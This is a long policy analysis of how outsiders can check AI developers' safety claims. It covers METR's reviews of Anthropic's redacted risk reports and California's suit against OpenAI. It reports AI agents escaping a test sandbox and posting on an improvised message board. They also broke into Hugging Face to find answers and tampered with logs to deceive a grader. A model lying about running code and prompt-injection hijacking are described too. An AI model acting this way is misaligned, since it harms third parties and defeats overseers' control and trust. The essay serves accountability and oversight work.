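That answer has some force, but the honest model and the deceptive one leave identical records only if the deceptive one recognises every test that matters. If it misses one in five, 300 clean runs still limit its failure rate to about 5%, but if it misses none, they are no evidence of how it behaves in use. Realistic and varied tests are harder to recognise, so good testing can still provide evidence against a hidden objective, even though it can't rule one out. Weighing that evidence requires knowing roughly how often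 the model recognises a test and what it does then. A developer may be able to estimate this, but an outsider reading the card for Mythos 5.2 can't, so for her the paper's warning mostly holds.

Another reply is that a developer could show that its safeguards would contain a misaligned model, instead of trying to prove that the model is aligned. Seth and Sankarapu regard this as a complement to their approach. Arguments about safeguards would suit outsiders quite well, because they can dispute a safeguard without knowing what goes on inside a model, as the Midas Project did with GPT-5.3-Codex.

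As a remedy, the paper proposes a voluntary trial in which an independent verifier reproduces a developer's internal evidence inside a secure computing environment and publishes the outcome, whatever it is. The paper estimates that the simpler parts are feasible today for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that full checks on the largest models are not. Anthropic's system card suggests that such evidence is worth having. In one session, an early version of Mythos 5.1 told a user that a new strategy had won "in my runs", though it had run nothing, and the internal readings indicated that it knew this. A reader of the conversation could have worked out that the model had no way to run code, but not whether it had lied or made a mistake. However, a Claude-based investigator picked out the finding and outsiders can't repeat the analysis, so readers have to take such evidence on trust unless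 a verifier can reproduce it.

### What a reader can test herself

Some results in the card are much easier to check. MASK is a public test of whether a model will contradict what it believes when a user or an instruction pushes it to. Anthropic ran the 904-prompt public version and reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest than Anthropic's other recent models. When told to, the model would write that the moon landing was fake, after noting in its reasoning that the claim was false but the harm was low.

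Anyone can download the same prompts and run them on a released model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If each prompt took three exchanges, with 1,000 tokens each way, the whole test would cost about $130. The researcher would have to guess at a few settings, such as how much thinking the model should do, so a small difference from Anthropic's figure would prove little, but a large one would be a good reason to ask questions. However, a developer can train on a public test, or a model can recognise it, so the results that are easiest to repeat may also be the easiest to game.

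A reader can also look for failures herself. If a developer claims that its model never does something, one transcript that other people can reproduce is enough to refute the claim, and she needs no access to the developer's records. But if she tries 300 times and fails to make the model misbehave, that doesn't prove the claim, because a more skilful attacker might have succeeded on the first attempt.

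A reader can't test a model before its release or repeat tests that depend on a developer's own material. OpenAI, for example, compared Astra with Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. Invited evaluators can check more, but they also face limits. For its assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days with the model, along with 212 benchmark scores from Anthropic, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR (2026) disclosed the same arrangement for Mythos 5.2.

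The model that answers a request may not be the one the card describes. When Fable 5.1's safeguards detect a request that looks like hacking, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. In one evaluation, Anthropic tested whether hidden instructions could hijack the model during coding work. Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests, and every successful attack came through its answers. An outsider who ran the same kind of test on Fable 5.1 could therefore end up publishing a finding about Opus 4.8.

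## Anthropic's redacted risk reports and METR's reviews

METR, the nonprofit that also assessed Mythos 5.1, has read fuller versions of Anthropic's risk reports than the public gets and has published its opinion of them. Readers can usually only guess at what a developer has withheld, but METR's reviews let them compare what a careful member of the public would have concluded with what a better-informed reader did conclude.

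Unlike its system cards, Anthropic's risk reports cover all its models together, including those that only its own staff use. The company published the first report in February 2026. The second, published on 14 August, is 186 pages long and covers the period up to 15 July.

### What Anthropic claimed in August

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* outlines the three dangers Anthropic considers in the August report: misaligned models acting in high-stakes settings, the automation of research and development, and help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said the risk of the most serious harms was still low. But Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also revealed an internal model, apparently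 more powerful than Mythos, that it did not plan to release.

Anthropic divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims, most of which concern one of three barriers to a catastrophe: the models probably can't do serious damage in secret, they probably don't have hidden aims that would lead them to try, and monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm if one did try. Anthropic thinks it "very unlikely" that a model has a severe, hidden misalignment that runs through all its behaviour, but thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model is misaligned in this way.

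Anthropic also made some damaging admissions, including that from May 2025 to April 2026 it ran 133 million contractor chats without the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. No outsider could have discovered this. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gave the company credit for disclosures it did not have to make, on the assumption, which any reader of the public version has to make, that it had not left out anything worse.

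### How METR came to read the private versions

METR first reviewed one of Anthropic's risk assessments in October 2025, when the company shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For a March 2026 review of another report, Anthropic showed METR five passages it had removed from the public version and answered more than two dozen of METR's questions (METR, 2026).

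A reviewer with this access can tell the public whether the redacted passages matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. This assurance is very useful to readers who can't see the passages, provided they trust METR.

METR also found faults in what Anthropic did publish. In February, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) replied in May that the survey provided little evidence because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly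 speed up AI research before automating it completely.

METR said that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests. It also published a second review to cover the corrections it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. Anthropic had therefore given METR the means to raise a specific objection, supported by evidence, that Anthropic then had to answer.

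### The October review of misalignment

METR next reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight" because they relied solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but did not alter any conclusions.

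METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. It based this mainly on the first of the three barriers in Anthropic's argument, the models' limited abilities, and gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

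That matters because the first barrier weakens as models improve. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe happens only if all three barriers fail, and that they fail independently. If the first has a 1% chance of failing and the other two have a 50% chance each, the overall risk is 0.25%. If a more capable successor had a 50% chance of getting past the first barrier, the overall risk would rise to 12.5%. But if the other two barriers each had only a 5% chance of failing, the same successor would pose a risk of about 0.1%. A reader who knows only that Anthropic and METR both called the risk "low" can't tell how strong the other two barriers are.

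Jurkovic and colleagues also read examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In the power-grid example, the researcher couldn't tell whether the missing pages contained good results or bad ones. Here, people who had read both versions could tell that the withheld material was unfavourable to the company, at least for monitoring. The public version made the monitoring look better than it was, but this doesn't show that Anthropic withheld the examples because they were embarrassing, since a description of how a model evaded a monitor could help someone do it again.

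### The November assessment of AI research

The second danger in the August report is that AI might speed up the development of more powerful AI so much that safety work can't keep up. METR investigated how much AI had already sped up development at Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

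Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests. Anthropic's models had improved on this index about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have understated its progress, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

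METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Readers can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence. It also included a table of the important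 evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss included estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of possible bottlenecks.

This is a much better redaction notice than SB 53 would require, because an independent reader wrote it and said how much the missing evidence mattered. But a promise of editorial independence can still be narrow. METR published its key findings, as Anthropic's chief executive had said evaluators should be free to do, but Anthropic still decided how much of the supporting evidence others could see.

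### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It warned that it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further improvement (Benzinga, 2026). A reader would reasonably have concluded that the speedup was below 2, but could not have known whether it was 1.3 or 1.9.

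*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was a factor just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

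The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic set its threshold at two. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company must judge whether AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the test is met if Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

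An outsider might have argued that the public wording broke SB 53, which bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, the subject of the report. But Anthropic would have a reasonable defence, since its best estimate really was below two and it had told readers that it was unsure. No outsider could have made the complaint in August, because nobody outside the company could compare the two versions until METR described the private one almost three months later.

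### What Anthropic told investors

By early November Anthropic had also filed an S-1, the registration statement a company submits to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before a public share offering. According to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in it that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR published its assessment on 5 November. Five days later, in an amended S-1, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

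The explanation is consistent with the policy, which counts expected as well as observed acceleration. It also lets Anthropic avoid conceding that its August report was wrong. The sequence doesn't prove that METR's work prompted the amendment, because Anthropic had the same data and its own reasons to be careful about what it told investors.

Those reasons include legal liability. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue over a material misstatement or omission in a registration statement that has taken effect. They don't have to prove that the company knew about the error, and good faith is no defence for the company. If a company sold $10 billion of shares and a misstatement caused them to lose a fifth of their value, the investors could claim up to $2 billion, 2,000 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. Wilful falsehoods can also be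 crimes.

| | Registration statement | Safety report under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Investors and the federal regulator | California's attorney general |
| Good faith | No defence for the company under section 11 | Excuses a false statement if it was also reasonable |
| Maximum cost | Investors' losses, up to the offering price, and other penalties | $1 million per violation |
| Whom it protects | People who buy the shares | The public, but only through the attorney general |

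Securities law is less strict about opinions than about facts. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong, though it can mislead investors if it omits important facts about its basis. Anthropic's judgement that it has met a threshold is partly an opinion about the future. Companies also have a reason to list every danger they can think of in a filing, since a warning makes it harder for investors to complain later. The phrase "may imminently meet" could therefore have been as much a legal precaution as a technical estimate.

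Investors also want different information. Someone who buys shares in an AI company may see faster research as good news, and a person who fears losing control of the technology has no claim under section 11 unless she bought shares. But she can read the filing for free, and on this question the filing, which carries heavier penalties, was more direct than the safety report.

### What a public reader would have missed

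A reader of the August report would have agreed with METR that the overall level of risk was low, but would have had a less accurate picture of several other matters.

| Question | Public information | What METR found or saw |
|---|---|---|
| Had AI doubled the pace of research by July? | Not yet | Anthropic privately thought it plausible |
| How strong was the monitoring? | Stronger than METR came to believe | Withheld examples of weaknesses |
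| Why was the risk low? | Limited abilities, alignment and safeguards | Mainly limited abilities |
| Was the acceleration lasting? | Possibly a single jump with one model | Scores of unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible |

The last row comes from Anthropic's internal models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. He thinks the internal models that METR added to the chart made that argument untenable. An outsider who made it in October would not have been careless, because she did not have the data on those models.

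But she could have learned some of this before METR published. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its September system card for Opus 5.5, and that a later card for a smaller model, Haiku, gave about 1.7. Outsiders could also draw conclusions from METR's estimate once it was public. The day after publication, Cotra concluded from the public text and Anthropic's policy that the company had probably already crossed its threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report.

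Her comparison isn't exact. METR measured the acceleration against Anthropic's progress between March 2024 and October 2025, and it warned that this period might have been unusually slow. The policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, which could be higher. Her objection was still specific enough for Anthropic to answer, and the amended S-1 partly addressed it four days later, whether or not anyone there had read her post.

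Cotra also tried to work out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so the growth rates of the two add up:

- growth in capability = growth in training compute + growth in software efficiency

If compute and software each used to contribute one unit of growth, the total was two. For the total to double to four while compute still contributes one, software must contribute three, which is three times as much as before. If compute used to contribute only half as much as software, software must contribute 2.5 times as much as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty. She then assumes that researchers' labour and the computing power for experiments matter equally in improving software, so labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Her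 final guess is about ten times, because new ideas also get harder to find.

In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Anthropic's record of how fast its algorithms had improved would be a much better check on Cotra's calculation, but it is among the evidence the company had METR remove.

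### The case for withholding

In one of its 2026 risk reports, Anthropic says it redacts text that would make misuse easier, and commercially sensitive text whose disclosure would not bring the public a "commensurate" benefit. The test for commercially sensitive text is stricter than SB 53's, which lets a company protect a trade secret however much the public would gain from knowing it. But Anthropic weighs the public benefit itself, though it says it will ask internal and external reviewers whether the redactions are appropriate. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the February report relied heavily on non-public evidence, but does not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

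The reason Anthropic gave in November, that the information could speed up rivals, is harder to classify. A company would want to keep such information secret for commercial reasons even if AI were harmless. But if faster AI research is dangerous, as Anthropic says it is, outsiders also have an interest in keeping it secret. A page explaining which uses of AI had sped up Anthropic's research most could help every other developer speed up theirs. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, conceded that the redactions would make METR's work harder for readers to check, but defended them on the grounds that the details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up.

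That is a good argument for withholding methods, but a weaker one for withholding totals, such as how much Anthropic's algorithms improved in a year. A rival that learned this figure would not learn how to improve its own algorithms, though it might decide to spend more on trying. The public would gain more from the figure than a rival would, because it bears directly on whether the company is approaching a point at which its safeguards can't keep up. But some forecasts may be impossible to summarise without disclosing the information behind them. METR says that some of the redactions are hard even to describe without revealing sensitive information, and an outsider can't judge how many.

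### A check that depends on consent

Anthropic deserves credit for inviting METR at all. METR said the access was unprecedented and exceeded its expectations, and used it to criticise the company in public. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but thought them acceptable in exchange for getting the report. Preparing for a review can also be useful in itself. Anthropic found its fourth break-in to a real system only because it was gathering transcripts for METR.

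However, Anthropic set the limits of the investigation. It could decline any request for information, and it cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic often cites its safety research as a reason for building frontier models, so the check would have interested many people who had no use for its algorithms. METR could report the cancellation but couldn't make Anthropic continue the check.

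METR depends on companies in other ways. It is funded by donations, so it has no paying clients to lose, but it can't do this kind of work without access. It acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and turned down an offer, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. METR deserves credit for disclosing all this, and its reviews don't read like those of a captured organisation. But a reader who trusts them is relying on the character of a few people whom the companies they assess may also want to hire.

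A company that expects a bad review can avoid one by not inviting a reviewer. It would look no worse than before, while Anthropic, which invited METR, got headlines about redacted evidence and weak monitoring. Mowshowitz endorsed a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Congress could then demand the full assessment without the company's consent, and could do the same to a developer that had never allowed a METR review.

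## The Hugging Face attack and California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can investigate a company without its consent. In autumn 2026 he subpoenaed OpenAI and then sued it over an attack that had started in the company's own tests. In July, without being told to, AI agents running on OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

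### How the attack came to light

OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, and an unnamed research model, which only a few staff used, could hack. The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from doing this, since they would have hidden the models' full ability. It ran the models in a sandbox with no direct route to the internet.

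Some of the tasks may have been impossible. In its August technical report on the incident, OpenAI says no model has ever solved 198 of them, or 22%. Yet these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Many agents that got stuck went looking for the answers instead. They reached the internet on 8 July through a flaw in an internal service and guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. Between 11 and 13 July they took over parts of its production systems and copied private code and data. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

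Hugging Face noticed the break-in and stopped it without outside help, and OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests only days later, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were safe. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert because agents in later test runs were attacking OpenAI's own systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. On 20 July, the two companies compared what they had found, and OpenAI told the public a day later.

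Accounts of the discovery differ. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first announcement that its own security team had discovered the activity. Bonta writes in his complaint that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it. The dates in the technical report suggest something in between. OpenAI's staff made the connection a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face's announcement, and Hugging Face supplied details that confirmed it.

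### Warning signs since May

The first announcement described an event in July, but OpenAI's August report traced the trouble back to May. On 8 May an agent in a training run needed files it could not reach, and tried and failed to force its way onto the internet. Four days later another agent left a note in a shared software service, asking any agent that had a certain file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the service. Around that time a team inside OpenAI saw some of the forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board.

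On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym took administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The staff who responded traced the activity to the test and to the message board, and the on-call team advised that the test didn't have to stop. The agents carried on until the service failed under the load on 4 July. OpenAI then discovered the takeover, took the service offline, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents found another way out a day later.

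OpenAI concedes that, with the benefit of hindsight, "some early signals" could have led it to act sooner. It says the importance of the message board was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" in early July. Needing hindsight is a good excuse for overlooking one odd note among millions of training runs, but a weaker one for the company's conduct on 27 June, when staff had already identified both the test and the improvised channel, and on 7 July, when it restarted tests two days after finding that agents had taken over part of its infrastructure.

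An outsider has only OpenAI's account of these decisions. The company hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, and it let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, study how the models had behaved. But Mission Local reports that the two nonprofits agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well its safeguards or its investigation had worked. Their review covered 26 June to 13 July, so it left out everything that happened in May. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, thought the researchers had done a good job but that their report hardly touched on "OpenAI's organizational failures".

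### Whether SB 53 required a report

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident and requires developers to tell the state about them.

| Incident | Further condition | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission | Death or bodily injury results | No known injury |
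| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm results; the risk itself means over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Far below that scale |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury results | Control lost, but no known injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get round its controls or monitoring | Not in a test designed to elicit this behaviour; shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

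The attack resembles what legislators were worried about. The law lists both a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control as routes to catastrophe. But three of its four definitions of a reportable incident require harm, a condition the Legislature added to some of them while amending the bill. If it had left losses of control reportable whether or not anyone was hurt, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report this one.

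The remaining definition, deception, requires a model to use "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis published in July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) found every element of this definition uncertain. They thought the agents might have used such techniques, but at the time nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

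OpenAI's August report partly answers this. Some models tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating from the automated grader, and their written reasoning was "highly explicit" about the aim of deceiving it. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors finally received, and that it found little evidence of attempts to fool human reviewers. A lawyer for the state could plausibly argue that the law covers a model that uses deception for this purpose, whether or not the deception works. OpenAI's lawyer could reply, also plausibly, that a program for marking tests is neither a control nor a monitor.

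The deception must also take place outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reads this as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking in a controlled setting and they knew of no plan to attack a real company. Their reading fits the words better, because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, and a test designed to elicit hacking is not designed to elicit deception, even if the models deceive someone during it.

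Arnold and Llerena consider the last element the hardest to meet. The incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and an attack with limited losses and no injuries falls far short of 50 deaths. However, this element concerns what the incident shows about future danger, and OpenAI has described that danger in strong terms, calling the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident" and later writing that it represented "a critical shift in the security landscape". But OpenAI also says that, in a test it built after the incident, running models with the instructions and surrounding software of its public ChatGPT product could make them more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. It could argue that the attack shows little about the risk from models in ordinary use.

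State officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report the attack. At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that it "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the Office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents. That is true, but neither remark explains which of the law's criteria the attack failed to meet. Snow also spoke 16 days before OpenAI published its evidence that models had tampered with their logs. His conclusion is defensible, but a citizen who disagreed with it would have no reasoning to dispute and no way to appeal.

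Arnold and Llerena object to the rule's design as well as its scope. A developer must determine whether its model was deceptive, and whether the incident reveals a higher risk, before it knows whether it must report. Reporting is largely meant to establish these facts. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws would have led to the same result. Any report would have been brief and closed to the public.

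The state's decision may also affect the yearly digest of incidents that SB 53 requires from January 2027. If the Office holds to Snow's view, its first digest could omit the best-known AI safety incident of 2026. Readers who saw a low number would have no way to tell whether developers had few accidents or had accidents that fell outside the law's definition of an incident. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the same hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

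### What outsiders could know about unreleased models

Before the attack, SB 53 had given the public very little information about models like the one mainly responsible. OpenAI had promised in its May framework to assess internal use in only some cases, and the law requires a transparency report only when a developer releases a model. OpenAI first described the research model as "pre-release", but corrected itself a week later and said it had never intended to release the model. It may therefore never have had to publish a report on it.

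OpenAI was required to publish a transparency report for GPT-5.6 Sol when it released the model, but the agents in the test ran without the filters applied to customers' requests. Even an accurate report on the released product would therefore have been a poor guide to what the same model might do inside the company.

The state may have known more from developers' confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. But SB 53 doesn't define "internal use", and a company could argue that testing a model isn't using it. Outsiders can't see the summaries, so they can't tell how OpenAI interpreted the phrase.

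They learned about other escapes haphazardly. On 20 July OpenAI disclosed that it had paused a different unreleased model after it left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins of their own within days of the Hugging Face announcement. According to Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents in September to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not made public. KQED points out that no law requires AI companies to tell the public about such events, so a developer's silence doesn't mean that nothing has happened.

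Arnold and Llerena list questions that the Hugging Face attack left open. The list is a fair guide to what a developer could disclose, though some of the answers would be much more dangerous to publish than others.

| Information | Use to an outsider | Risk of publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| How often agents left their sandboxes, and in how many runs | Follow a developer's record over time | Low, apart from embarrassment and lawsuits |
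| How long staff took to notice and respond | Judge the monitoring | Low after the incident is over |
| Which safeguards were off | Judge whether the incident says much about released models | Fairly low |
| How the sandbox worked and how agents got out | Judge whether the developer was careful | High until someone fixes the flaws |
| What an unreleased model can do | See a danger before it reaches the market | Rivals learn what is possible and may speed up |

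The sandbox details needed to stay secret only temporarily. OpenAI reported the flaws to the company that makes the software, and its August report explains in considerable technical detail how the agents got out. The last row is more difficult, because a rival can benefit from knowing that something is possible even without learning how. But outsiders can ask why a company took a week to notice an attack without having that information.

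*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* acknowledges that outsiders would struggle to confirm such disclosures. If OpenAI published a count of escapes, readers would still rely on OpenAI's monitoring to find them and on its staff to classify them. Publication would help most when someone else, such as a victim, had evidence inconsistent with the count.

Arnold and Llerena suggest regular reports on unreleased models, with minimum contents so that a company can't shorten its report by assessing less. They would let companies combine or anonymise some of the information, and would give officials the power to investigate further. They are mainly concerned with what governments know, but they also want some of the information to reach the public. They note that in the days after the attack, many of the best questions came from people outside government, including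 employees of OpenAI and its competitors posting online.

### The investigation and the lawsuit

A coalition of 15 states demanded more transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The office wrote that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model in July, which suggests that even state lawyers were unsure of the basic facts. Members of Congress also demanded records, with little success.

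Bonta opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). SB 53 doesn't empower the attorney general to demand a developer's records, so he had to rely on his office's general powers. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group, the business it controls, in San Francisco Superior Court.

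No court has tested the allegations in the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. In it, Bonta says that OpenAI repeatedly gave the public misleading assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure sandboxes. He also says that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, knew that its models were dangerous and its test environment flawed, and "ignored or missed signs" that agents had already escaped. He therefore considers the attack "entirely foreseeable". The dates OpenAI has given for the earlier warnings should help him argue this.

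Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked other targets, including foreign government databases of health information. He says OpenAI "recently admitted" to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

That number is alarming but hard to interpret. In the opening part of the complaint, Bonta doesn't explain what counts as losing control or how many test runs the 80 cases came from. An agent that opens a forbidden web page and a swarm that breaks into another company might each count as one case. OpenAI said in late July that its review had so far found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack, which could be true even if the figure of 80 is correct. To interpret the figure, readers would need at least a list of the cases with a one-line description of each.

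Bonta says that OpenAI has refused to provide such details and answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to people outside the company. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) describes this as an accusation of obstructing state investigations. OpenAI may have had lawful grounds for some of the redactions, such as legal privilege or another company's confidential information. But if Bonta is right, the state's chief law officer used subpoenas and still received documents much like those a member of the public gets. Unlike a member of the public, he can ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce the rest.

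OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said that OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with misaligned behaviour since the attack, publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. He added that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to share information with it. Anthropic and Meta have also reported break-ins, which supports his point about other labs but doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions. The case was still at its earliest stage in early December.

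### Why Bonta used older laws

The complaint's title page cites two statutes, neither of them SB 53, so Bonta is not suing for the fines SB 53 provides.

One of the two is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state can prove fraud under this law by showing that a company's statements were likely to deceive people, without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a particular customer relied on the statements. The other statute lets public officials act against a public nuisance, which is a substantial and unreasonable interference with something the whole community has a right to, such as clean air or an open road. California's courts have applied this idea to commercial conduct before, as in 2017, when an appeals court held paint makers liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was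 dangerous.

SB 53 could still matter indirectly. The Unfair Competition Law treats a breach of another law as an unlawful business practice, so the state could argue that OpenAI broke it by violating SB 53. Bonta's claim that OpenAI broke its own policies resembles a claim that it breached SB 53's duty to follow a published framework. But in the complaint's introduction, he uses the claim to show that the company's assurances were misleading and doesn't mention SB 53.

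The older laws have practical advantages over SB 53 for Bonta. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he objects to, but SB 53 provides only for fines. SB 53's ban on false statements also covers a narrow subject and has a good-faith exception, so it might not apply to a promise that a sandbox is secure.

The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the state would need 400 violations to reach the $1 million maximum for a single violation of SB 53. Courts have sometimes counted each misleading communication as a separate violation, so a company with hundreds of millions of users could reach that number easily.

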